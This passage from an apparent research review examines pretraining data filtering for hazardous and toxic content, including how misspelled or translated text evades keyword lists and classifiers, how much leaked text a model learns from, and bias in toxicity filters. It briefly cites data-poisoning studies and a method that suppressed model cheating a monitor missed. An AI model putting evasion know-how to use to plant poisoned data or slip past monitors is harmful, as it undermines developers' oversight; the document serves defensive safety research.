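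Running the classifier on every document would remove the limit, and published figures allow a rough estimate of the computation required. O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.25% of the training computation to classify 8% to 9% of their documents. Classifying all of them would have taken about 2.9%, or less if the flagged documents were longer than average. The computation needed for classification depends on the amount of text, while training computation also depends on the size of the model, so the share would fall to about 0.3% for a model of 70 billion parameters trained on the same text. Saving computation is therefore a weaker reason for a cascade when the model is large. Precision remains a reason, because a classifier with a threshold as low as 0.0105 might flag a great many harmless documents if it were run on the whole web.

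A developer who made this change would probably also need new training examples. Every web page that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier had first passed through the word list. The training data included papers reworded as lectures and exams, but no ordinary web pages on the target subject that lacked the listed terms.

### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues looked for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried these methods:

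- a small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text;
- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions describing what counts as harmful;
- the same large model with instructions that emphasised a different aspect of the subject;
- a comparison of how well two models predict a document, one of them specialised in harmful text, on the reasoning that the specialised model will find harmful documents less surprising;
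- FastText, a very cheap classifier that learns from words and pairs of neighbouring words;
- string matching against a list of named entities, scored by density.

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used models to write some. Answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology served as harmless ones. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The large model with instructions scored 0.96 and the small trained model scored 0.94. They left string matching out of this comparison because its list was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

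An F1 score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show how much text a filter misses. With a score of 0.94, recall could be anywhere from 89% to 100%, which means the filter could miss up to 11% of the target content. The test documents were fluent text written by a model, so they probably contained few of the errors and odd formats found on the web.

Chen and colleagues used the small model, which takes less compute, as their main filter. In one of two attempts to improve it, they added the list of named entities in parallel, so that either method could flag a document. This didn't consistently improve the balance between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. They suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the documents with those names. If so, a word list adds little to a good classifier, at least on a corpus of mainly unaltered text.

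In their other attempt, Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second step. The combined filter had the best F1 score but did not reduce harmful knowledge, and models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on that knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues think real pretraining documents may differ too much from the artificial ones they used for testing. It may also be hard to define harm in written instructions, whereas a trained classifier can learn the distinction from examples. The filter's score on tidy test documents was a poor guide to its effect on a model trained on web text, and there is even less reason to rely on such a score for altered text.

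Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, so the filter removed a third of the measurable knowledge. At the same threshold, performance on tests of general knowledge, prose, code, and chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

The word list in Deep Ignorance lowered accuracy on the full set of WMDP biology questions from 52.8% to 39.9%, which removed 46% of the accuracy above chance. This doesn't show that word lists work better than classifiers, because Chen and colleagues covered more subjects, trained different models and chose a threshold that protected useful knowledge, while the word list removed about a twelfth of its corpus. No one appears to have compared the two kinds of filter on the same corpus at the same rate of removal.

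### Classifiers and altered text

There also appears to be no published test of how well classifiers find altered text about dangerous technical subjects. They should do better than word lists, because a classifier uses the whole passage and one misspelled term may not change its decision. If the threshold is low, a document can lose much of its score and still be flagged. Classifiers should also be better at catching text that uses synonyms or plain descriptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use such methods for censorship, describes keyword filters as better suited to removing specific facts or events, and model-based filters as able to remove more abstract concepts and viewpoints.

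However, the advantage depends on the classifier. FastText learns from words and word pairs, so, like a word list, it loses evidence when a word is spelled in an unfamiliar way. Classifiers based on language models also receive text through a tokeniser, and a small classifier may be worse at recognising broken words than the large model it is meant to protect. A document containing such words could then get past the filter, and the large model could still learn from it.

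The nearest measurements come from classifiers for abusive or unsafe messages. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier and a test on 520 altered prompts. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over several categories of harm, was 0.496 on the original prompts. Normalisation converts look-alike characters, reverses digit-for-letter substitutions and repairs spaced-out words before classification.

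| Alteration | F1 without normalisation | F1 with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 |

Without normalisation, the classifier lost 4% of its score to look-alike letters, 16% to substituted digits and 18% to added spaces. A word list would have missed every altered term. Normalisation recovered most of the loss, including all of the loss from look-alike letters. It helps classifiers for the same reason it helps word lists, and a developer can run it once for both. But this evidence is limited because the classifier already scored low on unaltered text, the test used short prompts rather than web documents, and the normalisation program was written to undo these same alterations.

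A developer could also train the classifier on altered examples. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on both plain and altered toxic text generally did better than those trained on only one kind. Those trained only on altered text could still recognise plain text. A classifier for technical text could probably learn the same way, and a developer could generate the altered examples automatically. Neither Deep Ignorance nor Anthropic's study used altered examples in training, although the rewritten lectures and exams had a similar purpose.

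Other languages need more than normalisation. O'Brien and colleagues used an English corpus, so their results don't show how the list or the classifier would handle a French or Chinese paper. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly documented multilingual model, describes one solution for toxic text. Its developers used a multilingual model to convert each document into an embedding, then trained a separate small classifier on the embeddings for each of nine languages, including Chinese, Polish and Portuguese. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

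Removing a fixed share of documents is easy, but it doesn't adapt to how much target content there is. If 8% of the documents in a language were toxic, a filter that removed 5% could catch at most 62.5% of them. If only 1% were toxic, at least four fifths of what the filter removed would be harmless. A classifier for dangerous knowledge could follow the same design, but it would need expert-labelled examples in every language, and those collected for WMDP are mainly in English.

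### What developers disclose

Developers said a little more about filtering in 2026, but usually not enough to estimate leakage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the categories its filters covered and says that duplicates and near-duplicates were removed to reduce memorisation. It describes the filtering method only as automated and gives no error rates.

The most specific announcement came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. In October, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, before a planned release of its weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding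 success. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, lower than the 90.5% for a version without these measures but still higher than its predecessor's score.

This disclosure is more useful than most because it includes a comparison with an unmitigated version. But Moonshot changed the corpus and the practice tasks together, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from filtering the text. O'Brien considers the reduction fairly weak and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution.

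Results were less encouraging for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially biosecurity knowledge, by reusing an earlier model's filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's own researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. It concludes that results may depend on details of implementation, but notes that developers often leave out the figures needed for a comparison, such as how much data they removed. A filter could fail because of altered text, a narrow keyword list, a high threshold or a capable model's ability to work out missing facts, and too little has been published to tell these causes apart.

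Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Developers can filter such sequences by source organism, which avoids most of the problems with spelling and wording. The UK AI Security Institute observes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

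### The cost to useful science

Removing more text to make up for poor recall is acceptable only if the model doesn't lose too much useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing about a tenth of the training data seemed to have little negative effect on most tests. They write in a summary of the study that this persuaded them that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. In the version that kept the best MMLU score, they replaced the text removed from the final stage of training with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model saw about as much science as before.

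Their tests may not have covered the knowledge most at risk, though. They measured harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. These are also the subjects where a filter is likely to do the most damage to legitimate research. A model could keep its college biology and still be much less useful to someone developing a vaccine. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in chemistry and biology at their chosen threshold, but more aggressive filtering hurt those subjects most.

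Others in this dispute consider some loss unavoidable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that developers must either leave some dangerous content in the data or remove text useful for general abilities. *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, notes that false positives remove useful content from training. False positives can do more damage in its method, because the developer also trains the model against some of the text the filter selects.

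The best target for a filter depends on how closely the harmful and useful knowledge are connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly reports successes with whole areas of science and failures with more specialised topics. This makes the trade-off harder, because the broad filters that seem to work best also remove the most legitimate science. Cybersecurity may be harder still, since repairing a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

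Developers might avoid part of the conflict by giving different users different models. With ordinary filtering, each version needs its own pretraining run, so two versions cost about twice as much as one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes methods that produce several versions from a single run, with abilities close to those of models trained on separately filtered data. A developer could offer a version with advanced virology to approved laboratories and one without it to everyone else. False positives would then do less harm, since approved users would still have access to the knowledge. Developers would still have to recognise the target content, and a document in unfamiliar spelling or another language could still end up in the general version.

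## How much missed text undoes a filter

The harm from leaked text depends on how much gets past the filter. To measure this, researchers can leave a known share of the target content in the corpus, train a model, and test what it learned. No one appears to have published such an experiment with hazardous text, but several teams have run versions with substitutes such as Spanish stories.

### Spanish stories that the filter missed

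*Beyond Data Filtering* used a collection of simple children's stories in English and a language model's translation of them into Spanish, with the Spanish text as the target content. The researchers trained models with 64 million parameters on the English stories and a random share of the Spanish ones, which stood for documents a classifier had failed to detect. They then measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on Spanish text. A high loss means that the model knows little Spanish.

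The loss dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. A model trained after the filter missed 1% of the Spanish was noticeably better at the language than one trained after perfect filtering. The first few percent of missed text therefore seem to matter most, so a developer may gain more by catching the last of the target content than by making a poor filter mediocre.

In this experiment, though, 1% of the Spanish was about 7 million tokens, far more text than the few documents that might contain a rare technical fact.

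### Whether the share or the number matters

Image-generation models show a similar curve. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe ones, such as violent or sexual pictures. They tested each model with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
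|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Going from 0 to 1.2% added 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images from every model were unsafe, so a test without prompts designed to elicit the target content would not have shown the effect.

Even with no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues checked whether labeling errors explained this by removing every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, but 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They suspect that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. For text filters, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can similarly emerge from documents that a filter was right to keep.

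The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a collection of 1 million but 20.6% in one of 8 million. Training used each image in the smaller collection about eight times as often, but this repetition probably doesn't explain the gap, because training another model for twice as long on an unchanged mixture made almost no difference.

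For some kinds of content, the number of documents seems to matter more than their proportion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that roughly the same number of planted documents produced an unwanted response in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The difference may arise because ordinary images constantly train an image model towards harmless output, whereas clean text rarely contradicts something that appears only in the planted documents. Clean text would also rarely contradict a rare technical fact, but neither experiment tested facts.

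### How often a fact has to appear

Experiments with invented facts give a more direct idea of how much text a model needs to learn a fact. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) mainly tested whether training with less precise arithmetic makes models worse at learning rare facts. The researchers wrote biographies of 20,000 fictional people, repeated each one between 1 and 256 times, and mixed them into web text. They then trained models of about 40 million parameters on the resulting 1 billion tokens.

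The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100. With 4-bit arithmetic, a cheaper way to train, a model needed about one and a half times as many exposures to learn the same facts, although its loss on web text was only 2% higher. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact can therefore depend on technical choices unrelated to the filter.

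*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a more gradual rise in models of 360 million parameters. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Neither study gives a number of exposures below which a model can be relied on not to learn a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, between one training checkpoint and the next, a 1-billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the facts it had seen only one to ten times in that interval. Some of those facts may also have appeared earlier, or in passages that the count missed.

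A model can also see a fact thousands of times without learning it if the fact is a small enough part of the corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained models of 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, the models learned almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. A model trained with a 20% share for 16 times as long saw each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them.

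They explain this by the model's limited capacity. A small model lowers its average loss most by storing patterns that recur throughout web text, and a biography helps only when that person comes up. The model starts to store biographies once it is large enough that the remaining patterns in web text are worth less. From this argument they derive a threshold frequency f, the share of the training data that a fact needs to make up before a model of size M learns it:

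f ∝ 1/M^(1 + α),

where α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. Their theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the exponent they measured was 1.15.

At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Developers usually train larger models on more text, often in proportion to their size. A fact 14 times rarer in a corpus ten times as large appears about 70% as many times. By this rough calculation, as models and corpora grow together, the number of documents needed to teach a fact falls slowly, while their share of the corpus falls steeply.

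The form of the missed text also affects how much a model learns from it. Gu and colleagues added very short summaries to real Wikipedia biographies, each containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When the summaries amounted to 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, a model learned about four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many. A model can therefore learn more per token from a terse table or a page of notes than from ordinary prose, and a keyword filter may also be more likely to miss such text.

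### Filtering words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to catch target content inside pages about something else. Their models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

To get labelled tokens, they ran documents through a larger language model and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features, each with a short description such as "references to health and medical information". They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" was marked and not just its last word. They used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute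 and reads the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can be medical or refer to computers.

They tried two ways of filtering the tokens that the classifier flagged. Loss masking lets the model read a medical token as context but doesn't train it to predict the token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. At 521 million parameters, token filtering could remove as much medical knowledge as document filtering with less damage to knowledge of biology.

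The difference was much larger at 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured it as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the compute used to train the filtered model to the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 times for token removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to common health questions were often fluent nonsense, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

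These ratios can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of model size. At a 30-fold slowdown, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown is equivalent to shrinking the model to about 20 million parameters. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond their data.

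Much of the gap probably comes from the medical passages that document filtering left in otherwise non-medical pages. The document classifier was not obviously worse than the token classifier, since it had a higher F1 on its own test (0.94 against 0.89). But the two filters may have removed different amounts of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those passages.

### Wrong labels and stricter thresholds

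Rathi and Radford also tested how much classifier errors matter. They took the token classifier's labels and flipped a random share of them, so that some medical tokens became non-medical and the reverse, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The classifier was right about 89% of the time to begin with. If a is its accuracy and r is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

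1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The last term is there because flipping a wrong label corrects it. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less damage. The resulting curve has the same general shape as the Spanish one, although flipping labels in both directions also removes some harmless text.

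Their remedy is to lower the score at which the classifier removes a token. This removes much more harmless text, but they argue that it removes an even larger proportion of the target content. A large enough model can then learn the harmless subjects from what remains. To test this, they set thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. As the models grew, the strictest filters came closer to the goal of poor medical performance and good general performance, but they also reduced general performance at every model size.

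Rathi and Radford present lowering the threshold as a way to use poor classifiers, but they tested it with their best one. A lower threshold helps when the classifier gives a missed text a middling score. If a poor classifier scores an altered medical page no higher than a recipe, the developer would have to remove recipes too in order to remove the page. Requiring fewer matches from a keyword filter has the same limitation.

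Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on labels from a smaller, weaker one. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents. A developer might therefore be able to label tokens with a word list and use those labels to train a classifier that recognises more than the list does, if altered terms often appear in similar contexts to the listed ones.

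### Why altered text differs from random errors

The errors in the Spanish and label-flip experiments were chosen at random. Altered text produces systematic errors, because a filter that misses one page in a particular spelling, language or format is likely to miss other pages like it. Two filters with the same recall can therefore leave very different things for the model to learn.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 target facts, each in 100 documents, and a filter catches 95% of those 10,000 documents. If it misses documents at random, about five remain for each fact, and a given fact has only about a 1% chance of keeping more than ten. A small model like the ones Lu and Zhang trained would learn few of these facts. Now suppose the filter misses every document about five of the facts, because they appear only in a language its word list doesn't cover, and catches the rest. Recall is still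 95%, but those five facts each remain in 100 documents, and the model may learn most of them.

Random misses can be worse than systematic ones when facts are very common. If each fact appeared in 10,000 documents, random misses would leave about 500 documents for every fact, while the systematic gap would still affect only five facts. Dangerous technical details are more likely to be rare, so systematic misses are probably the greater concern for them. To find a systematic gap, a developer has to measure recall separately for each language, format and subtopic, because average recall won't reveal it.

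Random token errors also fragment a text, which translation and other alterations usually don't. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels, the medical tokens that survived could be isolated words. A translated page that gets past a keyword filter is complete, and its sentences still show how the facts are related.

### Training on missed text without keeping what it teaches

Another approach is to accept that the filter will miss some target content and try to limit what the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* does this with selective gradient masking. During training, the model calculates a gradient for each weight, which determines how that weight should change to reduce the loss. The method controls which weights each text can change:

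1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for target content. In the Spanish experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block of the network.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into target content, harmless text and text it leaves unlabelled because it isn't sure.
3. When the model trains on labelled target content, the training program sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
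4. When the model trains on text labelled harmless, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
5. Unlabelled text can change all the weights.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero and so deletes what they have learned.

Target content that the classifier missed is in the unlabelled group, so the whole network could learn from it, but most of what the network learned from it ended up in the reserved weights. Once labelled Spanish had trained those weights to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish changed them much more than unlabelled English did. This difference doesn't fully explain the result, because both languages changed the rest of the network by fairly similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

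They measured parameter leakage, or how much still reached the rest of the network. First, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish to find how much Spanish produced each level of Spanish loss. Then, for a model trained with masking, they looked up the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinary model the same loss and divided that amount by the amount of undetected Spanish the masked model had seen.

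In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. After the reserved part of the model was removed, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which gives a parameter leakage of about 0.007. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as the classifier missed no more than 40% of the Spanish. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, had higher leakage. Ordinary filtering has a parameter leakage of 1 by definition, because every missed token trains the whole model.

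Masking made the models slightly worse at English. The masked model's final English loss was about the same as that of the model trained with a 99% filter after 80% of its training. Masking removed Spanish no better than filtering when the classifier found all of the Spanish text. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of that text.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

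The Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* used the natural errors of a real classifier. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own classification service gave each article one main topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry or the environment.

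The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A higher number in the biology column means the method removed more knowledge, while lower numbers are better in the other columns.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

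The negative numbers mean that the filtered models became better at other subjects, because they had the same amount of training on a corpus with less biology. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it made the model slightly worse at everything else.

Both filters also worked well. The model seems to have learned little from the biology left in medical and chemistry articles, since removing those articles too raised the first figure by only one point. The researchers warn against relying much on this result, because a larger model might learn more from the same text. Biology also probably made up more of this corpus than hazardous text does of a typical one, and loss is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

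*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a related method that adds a separate module to the network for each restricted subject. In models of 800 million parameters, it removed the target subjects far better than filtering did when only some of the target text was labelled. As with masking, the unlabelled text was of the same kind as the labelled text. What the model learns from misspelled or translated text might also end up in the module if the model comes to process that text much like the labelled text, but no one seems to have tested this in pretraining. The closest evidence is from reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a similar method suppressed even the kinds of cheating that their monitor consistently missed.

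### Training against the removed documents

*DETER* uses the documents a filter removed as examples of what the model should not learn. The researchers ranked web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the tokens. They pretrained the model on the rest, but every 50 steps they took one step on pages in the top 5%, changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text.

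They judged the result by how many tokens from medical papers a model needed in further training to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model needed 2.09 million tokens with the method, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, the ratio was only 3.

All these amounts are small, far below the 85 million tokens or more that the filtered models needed to relearn biology in the Wikipedia experiment. The tests differ in many ways. In *DETER*, for example, the models had trained on web pages and then had to predict medical papers, so some of the quick improvement may have come from learning how such papers are written.

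A medical document that the classifier misses stays in ordinary training and is also absent from the set the model trains against. The method can offset what the model learns from that document only if its effect extends beyond that set. The models also became worse at medical papers and exam answers they had never trained against, so the effect does extend some way. In a test at 113 million parameters, the method made relearning harder even when the corpus was unfiltered, though it worked better with a filter. The researchers did not vary the number of documents the classifier missed, and they list the method's sensitivity to such errors as unresolved.

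### Whether larger models need better filters

In these experiments, filtering was generally more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that both document and token filtering caused larger compute slowdowns in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the range to 5 billion parameters and reports that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects kept widening.

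Other evidence suggests that a larger model will learn more from whatever the filter misses. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted new tasks into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In simpler experiments, a small model made some progress each time it saw a rare example, but training on common material erased that progress before the next example arrived. A larger model kept more of its progress and built on it, which likely explains why the larger models learned the rare tasks. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) likewise found that larger models memorise sequences of a given rarity earlier in training, even when the sequences have no structure that would make them easier to learn.

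The two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. A compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The unfiltered model learns much more medicine as it grows, so the gap can widen even while the filtered model improves. In Rathi and Radford's results, the filtered models did keep improving at medical text as they grew, but more slowly. A large filtered model can therefore be much worse at medicine than an unfiltered model of the same size and still know more than a small filtered one. Safety depends on how much the model knows rather than on the size of this gap.

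The effect of scale looks less encouraging when measured by the amount of text needed for relearning than when measured by compute slowdown. In *DETER*, models protected by document filtering alone needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up with unfiltered models at 113 million parameters and only 0.10 million at about 1 billion, even though the larger model had a better unfiltered model to match.

Results from small models may therefore be a poor guide to how much missed text would undo a filter for a large model. If leaked documents are too far apart for a small model to retain their content, a pilot run will suggest that the filter is good enough, but a larger model trained on the same corpus may still learn from them. The models in Deep Ignorance, which learned almost nothing measurable from natural leakage on one of the two tests, had 6.9 billion parameters. Some open-weight models are now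 hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering works better as models grow, but only up to a point, after which a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

The required recall may also rise with the size of the corpus. A corpus ten times as large, with the same mix of content, contains about ten times as many target documents. If the number of documents needed to teach a fact stays roughly constant, the filter must miss a tenth as large a share to leave the same number in the corpus, so 90% recall would have to rise to 99%. A keyword filter could not reach 99% if more than 1% of the target documents contained no listed term in a form it could match.

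## Toxic text: what filters miss, what they wrongly remove, and how models turn out

Word lists suit technical text better than toxic text. A virology paper can hardly avoid naming viruses and laboratory methods, but someone can insult an entire nationality in everyday words. Many words that seem worth listing also have innocent uses. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a hate-speech list over a sample of web pages, its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "slave", a word that histories of ancient Rome also use. Spelling also varies a lot in informal writing online, and people often replace a few letters of a swear word with asterisks.

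A page full of alarming words may be harmless, so Mendu and colleagues sort pages into three groups: toxic pages promote a harm, topical pages discuss it, and safe pages do neither. A guide to recovering from an eating disorder is topical and a page that encourages one is toxic, but they use many of the same words.

### What gets past the filters

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (another filtered web corpus). The table gives the share of pages in each group.

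| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The share of toxic pages in C4 is about half that in Common Crawl. Most of the difference is in sexual content, the main target of C4's word list. The share of hateful and violent pages is slightly higher in C4, but the list may still have caught some of them, because C4's other cleaning steps removed many shopping pages and so raised the share of everything else. If 2.1% of C4's documents are toxic, it still contains about 7.7 million toxic documents.

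That estimate could be wrong in either direction. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages but only 61% of the hateful and violent ones, so it may have missed a good deal of hate speech. Its precision was 87%, but it would probably be lower on the web, where toxic pages are much rarer than in this test.

Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity, caught only 51% of the toxic pages in the same test. Some of those pages contained conspiracy theories or advice on breaking the law, which the service wasn't mainly designed to find.

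Filters also differ in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven of them to text that mentioned a named person, in five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a FastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The other filters included two word lists, one that mostly matched sexual terms and another that mostly matched racist and misogynist ones. The choice of filter therefore affects which kinds of toxic text remain in the training data.

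Quality filters keep documents that resemble a trusted source. Two such filters increased the share of sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. One, trained to select text resembling Wikipedia, kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The other, trained the same way on pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

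A later audit compared filters with guardrails, models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 257,210 sentences that had passed two word lists and two toxicity classifiers. One guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 of them (1.1%) as toxic or demeaning to a group. But two linguistics students who read a sample of sentences from the audit would have kept 91% of those that guardrails had flagged, so the 2,948 sentences are better treated as possible misses than as confirmed hate speech.

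### What filters wrongly remove

In 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reported that C4's word list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used a classifier to find what they call African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in 12 pretraining corpora. The classifier identified 447,032 documents in the version of C4 made without the word list and 280,604 in the filtered version. The list therefore removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 7% of all documents.

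The classifier was trained on tweets and was often wrong about web pages, so not all of these documents were in the dialect. Native speakers who read a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, however confident the classifier was. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the removed documents were explicit song lyrics, which the list's users may have wanted to exclude. The 37% is a rough measure, but the gap is so wide that these errors probably don't explain all of it.

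Replacing the list with a classifier doesn't solve the problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American Language and in the English more typical of white Americans. Thirteen gave the pages in African American Language worse average scores, though averages don't show how many pages a developer would lose at a particular threshold.

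Filters can also remove text because of who it is about. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of this gap comes from pornographic actors, the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women. A developer would expect a list of sexual terms to cause some of this loss, but the training data still covers a smaller and different selection of women.

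Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern for transgender people. The C4 list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned them and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A hate-speech list flagged fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%). However, at least one of the four filters had flagged every sentence in the sample, so the percentages don't show how often a filter would remove an ordinary mention of a transgender person.

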